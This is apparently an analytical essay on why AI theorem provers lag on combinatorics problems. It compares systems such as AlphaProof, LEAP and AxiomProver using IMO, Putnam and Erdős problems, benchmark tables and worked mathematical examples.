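Everything in Lean has a type, such as "whole number" or "function from rational numbers to rational numbers". To write the proof of Problem 3, a prover has to come up with a type for the states, so its search space includes, as Wärn put it, something like "all types". The prover has to do a lot of work before it can tell whether it chose the right one.

Once somebody has found the type, it is short:

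```
Fin k × (Fin k → Fin B)
```

`Fin k` is a type with exactly k members. The first part of the pair records the latest small number, and the second records how many more times each small number has appeared than the least common one, a difference always less than B. Mathlib's existing rules are enough to prove that the type of these pairs is finite. A single tactic could introduce this type, but the difficulty is that neither k nor B appears in the problem. Both come from earlier lemmas, and nothing in the goal points to combining them this way.

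AlphaProof had to do all this inside one proof block, because Google DeepMind stated each problem as a single theorem. A tactic there can name an object with `let` or prove an intermediate claim with `have`, but it can't declare a new structure or set up a separate lemma for use in later attempts, as Joseph Myers did when he formalized the solution for Turbo.

The search makes it harder to reward the invention of useful definitions. Suppose one of AlphaProof's tactics introduces exactly the right type of state. The original goal remains, and the proof is now one step longer. The search will favour this branch only if the network estimates that the proof is closer to completion. The network could learn to make that estimate from earlier proofs in which a similar definition helped, but AlphaProof trains only on its successes. If it rarely solves problems that need such definitions, it will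 have few of these proofs to learn from.

A tree search can also lose work when it changes approach. When Newman gave up on the ranking and tried the differences, he kept the five propositions he had already proved. A tree search would keep them only if it had proved them before the two ideas split into separate branches, because one branch can't use what was proved in another.

TTRL may partly make up for the single block, as Myers suspected, but it is less clear that training on variants can give the network an idea it lacks. One easy variant of Problem 3 is to start with a single 1 and prove that every second entry is 1. A short induction proves this without using states, so practice on it may teach the network nothing about them. The variants that do require a state may be too hard to solve.

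The restriction can't explain the whole gap, though. LEAP can prove and store separate lemmas, and this didn't help it with the hard combinatorics problems in Lean-IMO-Bench. Myers also argued that much of mathematics consists of creating definitions and proving things about them, so a prover that can't do this is probably less useful outside contests.

### What intuition means

Discussions of this view often appeal to qualities such as "intuition", which are hard to test. In *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a former contestant wrote that combinatorics problems require "combinatorial taste", which involves playing around with the set-up until one understands it better and has an insight. Geometry, by contrast, relies on a mostly fixed set of techniques and configurations that contestants can memorize. The commenter thought it made sense that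 a narrow AI system would do better in subjects that are easier to systematize.

But the same commenter pointed out that if combinatorics problems had no structure, people would not get better at them with practice. Coaches have also reportedly got better at collecting techniques for the subject. Taste of this kind seems to come from experience, so there is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't acquire it.

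Newman ended each stage of his account with a list of the tools he had used, such as "if you get stuck, try more examples". His lists and Glen's account suggest at least four separate abilities, each of which one could test in a prover:

| Ability | Its part in Problem 3 | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a representation | Turning the list into dots on a grid, or into differences between counts | Supply the representation and see whether the prover can finish |
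| Guessing from small cases | Noticing that the small numbers settle into a cycle | Supply several worked lists and ask what they have in common |
| Proposing lemmas | Newman's six propositions | Supply the propositions without their proofs |
| Judging promise | Dropping the ranking but keeping the idea of a state | Show unfinished attempts and ask which ones led to a proof |

AlphaProof had some of these abilities in 2024, or had help with them. Gemini's candidate answers for the problem about Turbo included the correct one, so AlphaProof didn't fail there for lack of the right answer. Its network also judged how promising a partial proof was by estimating how far it was from being finished. AlphaProof could choose a representation or propose a lemma only through the tactics that its network happened to suggest.

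It is unclear how much a representation helps by itself. Glen believes that the right picture makes Problem 3 much easier, and he had expected about 40 contestants to solve it completely, but far fewer did. He also mentions a group who attempted the problem live, came up with the same kind of picture, and got no further. The marking scheme is consistent with their experience. It gave 1 point out of 7 for the L shape, 1 more for the back-and-forth between its two parts, and most of the credit for what came afterwards.

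A commenter on Newman's post thought the picture mattered more. Every solution the commenter had looked up used a similar change of representation, whereas Problem 6 needed as many steps but no new way of seeing the problem. The commenter added that combinatorics might be clumsier to write in Lean, in which case longer proofs alone could explain the difference.

### Putnam 2025

AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam exam are a useful test of this view because Axiom's mathematicians attempted the same problems and published a comparison. In Problem A3, Alice and Bob play a game in which they change a string of 0s, 1s and 2s one digit at a time without repeating a string. Bob wins by always switching the first nonzero digit between 1 and 2.

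A person could find this strategy from a small case. With two digits, a complete game might run like this, with Alice making the first move:

00 → 01 → 02 → 12 → 22 → 21 → 11 → 10 → 20

Alice now has no legal move, since 10 and 21 have both appeared. The game has used all nine strings, and Bob has answered each of Alice's moves with the other string in its pair. The pairs are 01 and 02, 12 and 22, 21 and 11, and 10 and 20.

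A3 supports the idea that solving a combinatorics problem can depend on one invention. But AxiomProver, a Lean prover, found the strategy, which counts against the claim that such systems can't invent. The commentary by Axiom's staff doesn't explain how AxiomProver found it, so it could have come from something like the small case above or after many failed guesses.

Problem B4 points the other way. It concerns an n × n grid of whole numbers, none of them negative. The entry in row i and column j is 0 whenever i + j is at most n, and each step down or to the right either leaves the entry unchanged or raises it by 1. If S is the sum of the entries and N is the number of nonzero ones, one must prove that

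$$S\le\frac{(n+2)N}{3}.$$

For n = 3, one such grid is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&2\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here S is 10 and N is 6, so the two sides are equal.

One of Axiom's mathematicians found a solution that fits in a single picture. It matches each position on a particular diagonal with a different entry equal to 1. The staff thought this picture would have been painful to formalize. AxiomProver instead wrote 1,061 lines of Lean that work through the properties of rows and columns case by case. The staff described the result as tedious bookkeeping, with less "aha" than the human proof.

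B4 shows that a prover can sometimes do without the insight that people would use. Checking cases would not have been enough, because the theorem covers every n and no computer can go through all the grids. AxiomProver had to find the four main lemmas its proof depends on. B4 is closer to Problem 6 than to Problem 3 in Wärn's comparison, because the statement already provides the grid and its entries, and the human proof only requires a matching between them.

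The strongest evidence against the view comes from outside combinatorics. Problem A4 is to find the smallest k for which 2,025 k × k matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes with its neighbours (the order of multiplication doesn't matter) and with no other matrix. Two of Axiom's mathematicians found separate constructions for up to ten matrices but no general one. AxiomProver made each matrix a projection onto the direction of a unit vector. Two such projections commute only if their vectors are parallel or perpendicular. The problem then becomes arranging 2,025 vectors in three-dimensional space so that only neighbours are perpendicular and no two are parallel.

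This is a change of representation that the people in the room had missed. But projections are standard objects in linear algebra, so A4 doesn't show that AxiomProver could invent something as specific to one problem as the state in Problem 3.

AxiomProver also solved B1, a problem about colouring the plane, without pictures. Its proof was geometric, and Axiom's mathematicians had to draw a diagram to follow it. People may draw because their working memory is small, and a prover may not need a substitute for drawing. These examples all come from problems that AxiomProver solved, so they can't show how often it fails for lack of an idea.

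### Predictions from 2024

Shortly after Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's results, another commenter in the LessWrong discussion offered to "bet a lot" that the system would fail on almost any combinatorics problem. This was only partly a prediction, because the announcement had already revealed the two failures, and somebody asked whether the commenter had guessed before reading the announcement. The forecast was fairly accurate, since AlphaProof failed on most of the combinatorics problems in formal-IMO even with its largest compute budget.

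The same commenter expected such methods to do well on "ad-hoc & constructive" problems, since these often require trying small cases, spotting a pattern and generalizing, which machines can do faster than people. The commenter thought algebra and combinatorics were less mechanical and left more for the solver to generate, but AlphaProof turned out to be strong at algebra. The commenter also called olympiad problems "quite similar in nature", and somebody replied by quoting Po-Shen Loh, a former coach of the United States team, in *AI achieves silver medal standard*. Loh said that the national coaches reject proposed problems that resemble anything from an earlier contest, so remembering old solutions isn't enough.

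*Thoughts on the present and future of AI and problem solving* (2024), by a retired contestant who also does machine learning research, argued at greater length that combinatorics should be the hardest olympiad subject for AI. Its search space has almost no structure, its solutions often require constructions, and solvers depend on experiments that no AI system carried out deeply or explicitly enough. An IMO gold medallist had advised the writer to stop studying combinatorics from olympiad books and read about algorithm design instead. The writer proposed giving provers separate components that generate examples, form conjectures from them, and generalize.

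The writer was right that combinatorics would remain the hardest subject outside geometry, but too pessimistic in regarding language models as "language models and nothing else". LEAP runs on a general-purpose language model, and by mid-2026 it still had difficulty only with the hard combinatorics problems in Lean-IMO-Bench. Whether LEAP did well because it drafted proofs in ordinary language is a separate question.

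By 2025, forecasters were paying more attention to what individual problems required. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* before that year's contest. It warned that even a gold medal for AlphaProof might reveal little, because brute force could be enough if none of the problems needed much creativity.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* concluded that the five easier problems mostly called for doing "what's obvious", whereas Problem 6 needed nearly every skill that IMO problems test. Problem 1, one of the five, and Problem 6 are both combinatorics problems. Seed-Prover and Aristotle proved Problem 1 but not Problem 6, which fits the view that inventions are the obstacle. But Problem 6 was also much harder for people.

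## The view that the problems are harder for every solver

Combinatorics problems may simply be harder, with Lean contributing little to the gap. If so, students and AI systems that write ordinary prose should struggle with them too. A variant of this view is that "combinatorics" covers such different problems that a low score may come mainly from a few difficult types.

### The tiling problem

Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO is the best fit for this view. It asks for the fewest non-overlapping rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in every row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid.

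An obvious arrangement leaves one diagonal uncovered. The first and last rows then need one tile each and every other row needs two, which makes 4,048. A 4 × 4 grid shows that this is wasteful. The diagonal arrangement needs six tiles there, but five are enough. In this picture each letter is a tile and the dots are the uncovered squares:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The same pinwheel pattern works whenever the side of the grid is a perfect square. Since 2025 is 45², the large grid takes 44² = 1,936 tiles measuring 45 × 45 squares and 176 smaller tiles along the edges, for a total of 2,112.

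Proving that no arrangement does better is at least as hard. One proof reads off the column of the gap in each row, from top to bottom, which gives 2, 4, 1, 3 in the small grid. Let a be the length of the longest increasing run that one can pick out of this list, skipping entries where necessary, and let b be the length of the longest decreasing one. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres guarantees that ab is at least n, the side of the grid, so a + b is at least 2√n. The solver then has to show that every arrangement needs at least

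$$n+a+b-3$$

tiles. For n = 2025 this is at least 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112. In the small grid, a and b are both 2 and the bound is 5.

Google's and OpenAI's experimental language models each scored 35 points by solving the other five problems in prose, but both failed on this one. The Sun's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* reports that the IMO's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI arranged its own grading. Because no language model received any partial credit, Epoch AI infers that none found even the number 2,112. Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro got no further than 4,048.

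Students did hardly better on Problem 6. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that 569 of the 630 contestants scored zero on it and six solved it. The digest is not a careful source, since it wrongly calls Terence Tao the IMO's founder, but its count of six is consistent with the five perfect scores that year. Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team and rates the difficulty of IMO problems, gave this one a 50. Only two other problems since 2000 have that rating.

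### An easy problem that models found hard

Problem 1 of the same contest is some evidence against this view. Chen rated it 5, the easiest of the six, but no publicly available model solved it when tested by MathArena, a project that runs models on new contests. The best of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved a number theory problem rated 25, and Epoch AI notes that it also earned significant partial credit on two problems rated 15, one in number theory and one in algebra.

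This is the problem about "sunny" lines, which are parallel to none of the sides of the triangular array that the n lines cover. With n points on each side, a person can shrink the problem in a few steps:

1. The border of the triangle contains 3n − 3 points.
2. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n.
3. When n is 4 or more, 2n is less than 3n − 3. At least one line must therefore run along a side.
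4. Removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, and the number of sunny lines hasn't changed. Repeating this leads down to n = 3, which one can check by hand.

Google's and OpenAI's experimental models solved the problem, but they needed paragraphs of algebra for the last step, which Chen's solution handles in a single sentence. Epoch AI suspects that language models lack the spatial intuition to see that what remains is a similar triangle.

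These models were writing prose, so their trouble can't have come from Lean. People found the problem easy, so it wasn't hard for every solver either. The trouble looks more like a weakness that language models have with or without Lean, although the evidence here is a single problem that is partly geometrical.

### ComBench

*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to CombiBench, is a larger test of combinatorics in prose. It consists of 100 olympiad problems from 15 competitions. For half of them, a model writes only a proof. For the other half, it must also produce a concrete object, such as a colouring, a tiling or a graph, in a format that a program can check.

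Another language model grades each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7, using guidelines that experts reviewed. If a proof gets a high grade but its object fails the check, the grade drops. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because such proofs often had a hidden gap. Some contained a claim that an object existed but no full description of it.

The table shows the percentage of available points, averaged over four attempts at each problem. The last column counts only the best of the four.

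| Model | Proof only | Proof and object | All problems | All problems, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 68.4 | 65.4 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1 | 64.5 | 60.3 | 74.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.5 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.8 | 52.6 | 45.2 | 62.1 |
| Six other models | 16.1–21.8 | 17.4–28.8 | 16.8–24.9 | 27.6–36.6 |

Even the strongest model in the test lost about a third of the points, though the test did not involve Lean. All four leading models did worst on problems that ask whether an object exists or how to construct one, and best on counting and graph theory. Problems about games and processes, such as the ones about Turbo the snail and Confucius's blackboard, were also among the harder types. The same model would therefore look much better at combinatorics on a benchmark full of counting exercises than on one full of constructions.

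Finding an object and proving things about it seem to be partly separate skills. Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.5 by 19 points on the problems that required only a proof, but on the problems that also required finding an object, its best attempts earned 83.7% of the points, against 77.7% for GPT-5.5.

Zhang and colleagues also classified each proof that did not get full marks by its main fault. Of these proofs, 41% lacked the central idea of the solution, and another 20% proved or optimized the wrong thing. A better Lean library would not fix either fault, and one would expect both if the main difficulty is finding the idea.

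But ComBench can't show that combinatorics is harder for these models than other subjects, because it contains no algebra or number theory problems. A model that scores 65% on it might also score 65% on equally hard number theory problems.

### Full marks in 2026

About a month after ComBench appeared, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0, had earned full marks at the 2026 IMO. According to Jurnalul, the IMO's organisers graded only these two AI entries. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Moonshot's models got their full marks in the same private test as Axiom's. In a statement quoted by The Straits Times, Xiaohongshu called its result the first perfect score by a large language model under the official process.

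Those six problems included the combinatorial game in Problem 3, so systems that write prose can now solve at least some hard olympiad combinatorics, though one contest doesn't show that they can do so reliably. The models in ComBench are older than the best ones of late 2026, so its scores probably understate what the newest models can do.

### What students find hard

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved Problem 6, which only five students solved, but missed Problems 3 and 5. If difficulty were the same for every solver, it should have missed the problems that most students missed.

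The students earned their points differently, as the medal threshold shows. Gold required 29 points, and Problems 1, 2 and 4 are worth 21 together, so a student who scored nothing on Problem 6 needed at least 8 of the 14 points for the two combinatorics problems. There were 58 gold medals but only five full solutions to Problem 6, so most gold medallists must have relied on combinatorics, unless many of them earned a lot of partial credit on it.

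Expert ratings show a similar pattern, though the difference is smaller. Chen gave Problem 6 a difficulty rating of 40 and gave 35 to one of the two problems that AlphaProof missed.

Combinatorics problems do tend to appear later in each session, where the harder problems are. The 60 problems set from 2016 to 2025 divide by main subject as follows:

| Place in the contest | Combinatorics | Algebra and number theory | Geometry |
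|---|---|---|---|
| Problems 1 and 4 (usually the easiest) | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Problems 2 and 5 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| Problems 3 and 6 (usually the hardest) | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Eight of the 18 combinatorics problems were in the hardest slots, compared with seven of the 27 in algebra and number theory. A few problems could be classified under another subject, but the tendency is fairly clear.

This can explain part of AlphaProof's gap, but not most of it. On these ten contests, a prover that solved every problem in the four easier slots and none in the two hardest would solve 74% of the algebra and number theory problems and 56% of the combinatorics problems. That 18-point gap is the widest possible for a prover whose chance of solving a problem depends only on the problem's slot and never rises with difficulty. With its largest budget on formal-IMO, AlphaProof came close to 74% in algebra and number theory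 but solved only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

The comparison is rough, because formal-IMO also includes problems from earlier decades and two problems in the same slot can differ a lot in difficulty. But difficulty could explain the remaining gap only if combinatorics problems were much harder than others in the same slots. Students' scores on every problem, sorted by subject and slot, would show whether they are.

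### Erdős problems

In research mathematics, combinatorics has been one of the first areas in which machines have solved open problems, the opposite of what we would expect if it were especially hard for them.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them in combinatorics and number theory. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports running Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 of them that already had Lean statements. In this system, Gemini 3.1 Pro plans a proof, writes Lean code, reads the error messages and tries again, and it can hand smaller goals to AlphaProof. The system solved nine of the problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

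| Erdős problem | What it is about | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 12, parts (i) and (ii) | How dense a set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger ones | Mainly number theory |
| 26 (a variant) | The density of sets of whole numbers after a shift | Mainly number theory |
| 125 | Sums of two numbers written with only the digits 0 and 1, one in base 3 and the other in base 4 | Borderline |
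| 138 (a variant) | How long a two-coloured list of numbers can avoid equally spaced numbers of one colour | Combinatorics |
| 152 | Sets in which sums of different pairs are always different | Combinatorics |
| 741, parts (i) and (ii) | Splitting a set in two and adding up pairs within each part | Combinatorics |
| 846 | Infinite sets of points and how many lie on a line | Combinatorics |

By this count, five of the nine are clearly combinatorial. (The nine come from seven numbered problems, since two of them have two parts each.)

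Problem 846 shows how much invention such a proof can contain. Suppose that from any finite number of points in an infinite set, one can keep a fixed share with no three on a line. The problem is whether the whole set can always be divided into finitely many parts, each with no three points on a line. It cannot, and the counterexample treats the points as connections between dots.

1. Take infinitely many dots and give them numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, … that grow very fast. For every pair of dots i and j, draw the point (xᵢ + xⱼ, xᵢ² + xᵢxⱼ + xⱼ²).
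2. Three dots have three pairs, which form a triangle. The line through any two of the three corresponding points has slope xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ, so all three lie on one line. The fast growth is there to keep other points from lining up by accident.
3. Given finitely many connections, one can always divide the dots into two groups so that at least half of the connections run from one group to the other. Those contain no triangle, so at least half of the points have no three on a line.
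4. But if one divides *all* the connections into finitely many parts, Ramsey's theorem guarantees that some part contains a triangle. That part has three points on a line.

David Wärn had argued that a search through Lean steps rarely finds a change of representation like this. However, AlphaProof Nexus reasons in ordinary language first, and graphs are standard objects.

Problems like these suit a Lean system better than olympiad combinatorics does. Most are about sets of whole numbers and can be stated in a line or two of Lean. None has a board, a player or a sequence of moves. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that their successes are concentrated in areas such as combinatorics, convex optimization and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and proofs often divide into manageable parts. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, complain that Mathlib has too little combinatorics. Both can be right,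 because sums of sets and games with hidden monsters need very different definitions.

The choice of solver mattered more than anything in the problems themselves. Tsoukalas and colleagues went back to the nine solved problems with simpler systems. A basic version, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked with Lean's error messages but without AlphaProof, solved all nine, although the hardest cost more. AlphaProof alone solved none, and neither did the basic version with smaller Gemini models. The statements, the checker and the library were the same each time. (The comparison favours systems built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, since a system built on that model had picked out the nine by solving them.)

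Other Lean provers have had similar results. *h1* (2026) lists eight targets from the same collection of open conjectures that its prover proved, including another statement about colourings and equally spaced numbers. Two more were about graphs, and their statements needed correcting first.

The most famous result was first proved in prose. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes as the first AI proof that a top journal would probably accept from human authors. About a week later, Logical Intelligence, the company behind a Lean system called Aleph Prover, announced a machine-checked version in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar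 Unit Problem Disprove* (2026). If the company's account is right, formalizing the proof in Lean does not seem to have been very hard once the idea existed.

### Lehmer's conjecture

A proof from September 2026 shows how much the length of a Lean proof depends on the idea behind it. In 1965 D. H. Lehmer considered the arrangements of a collection of objects, some of them identical, where each step swaps two adjacent objects that differ. He conjectured that one can always visit every arrangement without repeating any, except for detours that go one step off the route and straight back.

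With two 0s and two 1s there are six arrangements. Four of them form a loop:

0101 → 1001 → 1010 → 0110 → 0101

The other two are 0011, one step from 0101, and 1100, one step from 1010. Each takes one detour.

*A proof of Lehmer's permutation conjecture for neighbor-swap graphs* (Verhoeff 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 found the idea that makes this work in general. The idea is to cut each arrangement into pairs, so that 0101 becomes 01|01. Swapping the two objects inside a pair changes the arrangement but not the contents of the pairs. The arrangements whose pairs have the same contents therefore form a cube, with one dimension for each pair of unlike objects. The loop above is a two-dimensional cube, or square. The detours lead to arrangements such as 00|11, in which every pair holds two identical objects, so swapping them changes nothing.

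When every object occurs an even number of times, an arrangement can't have exactly one unlike pair, because the two objects in that pair would then occur an odd number of times. So apart from the detours, every cube has at least two dimensions, and a loop can pass through all its corners. The proof joins these loops into one large loop. When only one object occurs an odd number of times, the proof combines this result with a theorem from 1992. That theorem already covers the cases where two or more objects occur an odd number of times, apart from some known exceptions.

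Verhoeff had spent about six months on a different proof with earlier Claude models. It was almost 200 pages long, and its Lean version had more than 100,000 lines. Opus 5.5 was then told to find a simple proof from scratch, and did so within a couple of hours. The final Lean development has about 37,700 lines, of which about 10,800 cover the new cube argument and another 8,300 cover the theorem from 1992. Aristotle, the prover that had missed Problem 6 at the 2025 IMO, wrote the Lean code for both parts.

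The two versions aren't a controlled comparison, since they rely on different earlier results. But the conjecture, language and library stayed the same while the code shrank by nearly two thirds, so at least some of the bookkeeping that people blame on Lean may come from formalizing a clumsy proof.

### The problems that gave way

Successes with open problems are a biased sample, because the problems that make the news are the solved ones. AlphaProof Nexus failed on 344 of its 353 problems. In some of those failures, it left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the problem, or relied on supposedly known theorems that don't exist. Tsoukalas and colleagues don't sort the 353 problems by subject, so the five successes in combinatorics could reflect a strength in that field or just many combinatorics problems in the list.

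An open problem may also be easier than an olympiad problem. Some of Erdős's questions have stayed open because few people tried them, while a committee selects IMO problems to be difficult and new. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that about 380 of roughly 1,000 Erdős problems had been solved by September 2025. People, AI systems or both together solved another 50 or so in early 2026, which still left more than half the list open.

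A list of problems chosen in advance shows failures as well as successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open conjectures in Lean for a system to prove or disprove. Sorting results on such a list by subject would show whether combinatorics is really a strength.

People also still solve combinatorics problems that AI has failed to solve. According to the University of Virginia's *UVA mathematicians surpass AI breakthrough discovery*, three mathematicians disproved a ten-year-old conjecture about Schubert polynomials, which encode information about orderings, after advanced AI tools had failed to do so. Computers had confirmed the conjecture in every small case they could check.

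## Evidence that separates the explanations

All four views predict low scores in combinatorics, so another low score can't help us choose between them. They differ on what would help. The table shows how each view predicts the gap between combinatorics and other subjects will change when one thing is varied. The gap matters more here than the score, because a change that helps every subject equally supports none of the views.

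| Change | Formalization is the obstacle | The library is the obstacle | Provers lack insight | The problems are harder for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write the Lean statement | Narrows if the trouble is in the statement, but not if it is in the proof | Little change | No change | No change |
| The prover receives the answer | Little change | Little change | Narrows where the answer hints at the idea | Little change |
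| The prover receives an ordinary-language proof | Little change | Little change | Mostly closes | Mostly closes |
| The library grows | Narrows a little | Narrows a lot | No change | No change |
| The prover gets more compute | Narrows slowly | Narrows slowly | Little change for a search in Lean | Combinatorics improves as fast as equally hard problems elsewhere |

There is already some evidence on the first and last rows. Experts wrote the statements for the 2024 IMO and for Lean-IMO-Bench, and provers still lagged on hard combinatorics. Extra compute helped AlphaProof much less in combinatorics than elsewhere, which fits the insight view best, though very long proofs could have the same effect. The last two columns are so similar that these changes can barely separate them. Comparisons with students are more useful for telling them apart.

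### With and without the answer

Many olympiad problems ask for a value as well as a proof, and the value can be a strong hint. Someone who knows that the answer to the 2025 tiling problem is 2,112 might notice that it equals 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3 and suspect that the square root of 2025 matters. The answer to the problem about Turbo the snail, 3, is a much weaker hint about how to cross the board.

Liu and colleagues ran ten models on CombiBench twice, once with the right answers in the Lean statements and once with blanks. The table shows how many of the 100 problems each model solved:

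| Model | Attempts per problem | With the answer | Without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Kimina-Prover | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| o1, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 2 each | 2 each |
| Three small Lean provers | 16 | 0 each | 0 each |

Kimina-Prover solved seven problems with the answers given and seven without, but this is only weak evidence that having the answer doesn't help. Of the 100 problems, 45 have an answer to hide, and the other 55 are the same in both tests. The answer can help only if the model can prove the result but can't find the answer itself. A model that solves seven problems will rarely be in that position, because the problems it can prove tend to have easy answers.

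CombiBench's problem about the orderings of the numbers from 1 to 8 that leave no even number in its original place has an easy answer of this kind. It takes one line to work out:

$$8!-4\cdot 7!+6\cdot 6!-4\cdot 5!+4!=24{,}024.$$

Inclusion-exclusion starts with all the orderings, subtracts those that leave a given even number in place, adds back those that leave two in place, and so on. Giving the result to a model that can already compute this sum does not help it.

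### Easy Mode and Hard Mode

In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) counted right answers and finished proofs separately. They follow the Lean community in calling a statement "Easy Mode" if it contains the answer and "Hard Mode" if it leaves a blank for it.

A school problem from miniF2F illustrates the difference. A positive number x satisfies 2x² = 4x + 9 and equals (a + √b)/c in simplified form, and the task is to find a + b + c. The solution is x = (2 + √22)/2, so the sum is 26. The original Lean statement includes this answer and also gives c = 2.

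The Hard Mode version removes both hints but introduces a new mistake, so algebra problems can evidently be mistranslated too. To express "simplified form", the version assumes that a and c have no common factor, although both are 2. No whole numbers satisfy all its assumptions, so a prover could put any number in the blank and still prove the theorem.

Their system, DAP, first has GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, solve the problem in prose. The model checks and corrects its own solution for up to 30 rounds, then writes the answer into the Lean statement. Goedel-Prover-V2, a Lean prover with 32 billion parameters, receives this statement without the reasoning and makes 32 attempts at the proof.

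The table covers only problems that ask for an answer:

| Benchmark | Main content | Problems | Right answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CombiBench | Combinatorics | 45 | 32 | 1 |
| FIMO-Hard | IMO-level algebra and number theory | 70 | 43 | 0 |
| PutnamBench | Undergraduate contest problems, few of them in combinatorics | 340 | 293 | 19 |
| miniF2F-Hard | High-school algebra and number theory | 197 | 197 | 168 |

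On CombiBench, DAP answered 32 problems correctly but proved only one, so finding the answer was not its main difficulty. But DAP also proved few of the problems it had answered correctly in other subjects. It proved none of the 43 from FIMO and only about 6% of those from PutnamBench. Goedel-Prover-V2 is too weak on problems this hard to show a gap between subjects, whether or not it is given the answer.

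The overall CombiBench scores show no effect either. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 10 of the 100 problems when it started with the official answers. DAP, which had to find them, solved 9 with self-checking and 10 without it. (The paper's headline score of 10 comes from the run without self-checking.)

Liu, Yin and colleagues classified ten wrong answers that remained after self-checking on CombiBench and ten on FIMO-Hard. Three of the ten on CombiBench came from misunderstanding the problem, compared with none on FIMO-Hard. On a 2010 IMO problem, for example, the model used an operation that isn't in the rules. Self-checking reduced arithmetic slips on FIMO-Hard from nine to four but left the number of misunderstandings on CombiBench unchanged. These mistakes happen in prose, before the prover writes any Lean, so neither view about Lean can explain them.

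LEAP, a stronger prover, provides a better test. *LEAP* shows one Lean-IMO-Bench problem that asks for all functions with a given property, and the problem's statement already lists those functions. LEAP failed on six of the benchmark's eight hard combinatorics problems. If their statements also include any answer the problem asks for, the gap on hard problems would remain even when the prover is given the answer.

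### How informal-first provers work

In July 2025, in the discussion that Zgonnik began, Joseph Myers suggested that combinatorics might favour provers that solve a problem in ordinary language and then formalize the solution, because ordinary and formal solutions differ more there than in other subjects. A prover that searches directly in Lean has to find the solution and formalize it at the same time.

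LEAP separates the two steps. If it can't turn a prose proof of a goal into Lean, it does the following:

1. It writes a plan in prose that reduces the goal to several lemmas.
2. It turns the plan into a Lean sketch. The sketch must prove the goal completely from the lemmas, and only the lemmas themselves may remain unproved.
3. A language model judges whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a proof.
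4. If the plan passes, each lemma becomes a new goal. If LEAP later gets stuck, it can return to an earlier goal and try another plan.

The third step, the reviewer, was essential for Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam exam, the one about patterns of rises and falls. LEAP solved it within two runs with the reviewer but failed in all eight runs without it. In one failure, LEAP expanded the definitions in a goal, then proposed a lemma that reversed the expansion and was therefore identical to the original goal. Lean accepted the sketch because the goal follows from itself, and LEAP kept repeating the cycle.

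A5 therefore needed something that could tell a promising plan from a useless one, which Lean's checks can't do. The test covered only this problem, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer matters more in combinatorics than elsewhere.

Other systems divide the work differently. *LEAP* reports that Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 use general language models for the informal reasoning and specialized models for the Lean steps. *Discover and Prove* reports that the first Seed-Prover writes whole proofs made of lemmas and improves them using Lean's error messages, the lemmas it has already proved, and summaries of its earlier attempts.

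*Seed-Prover* (2025) gives results by subject for past IMO problems, which invite a comparison with AlphaProof's best results on formal-IMO:

| Subject | Seed-Prover | AlphaProof, largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 72 of 85 (85%) | 73% |
| Number theory | 42 of 55 (76%) | 76% |
| Combinatorics | 7 of 14 (50%) | 20% |

Myers's suggestion predicts this pattern, with the largest difference in combinatorics. But the two systems were tested on different problems, and only 14 of Seed-Prover's were in combinatorics, compared with 77 in formal-IMO. Those 14 may be unusually easy to state in Lean. Even if they are typical, solving 7 out of 14 is compatible with a true success rate from about 23% to 77%.

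### With and without written reasoning

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 offers a more controlled comparison because the same model can work in two modes. In one it writes out its reasoning before the Lean proof, and in the other it writes the proof straight away. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* reports results for a large model with 671 billion parameters and a small one with 7 billion:

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Large, with reasoning | Large, without | Small, with reasoning | Small, without |
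|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CombiBench (77 problems, answers supplied) | 16 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| PutnamBench | 32 | 22 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| miniF2F | 32 | 82.4% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 68.0% |

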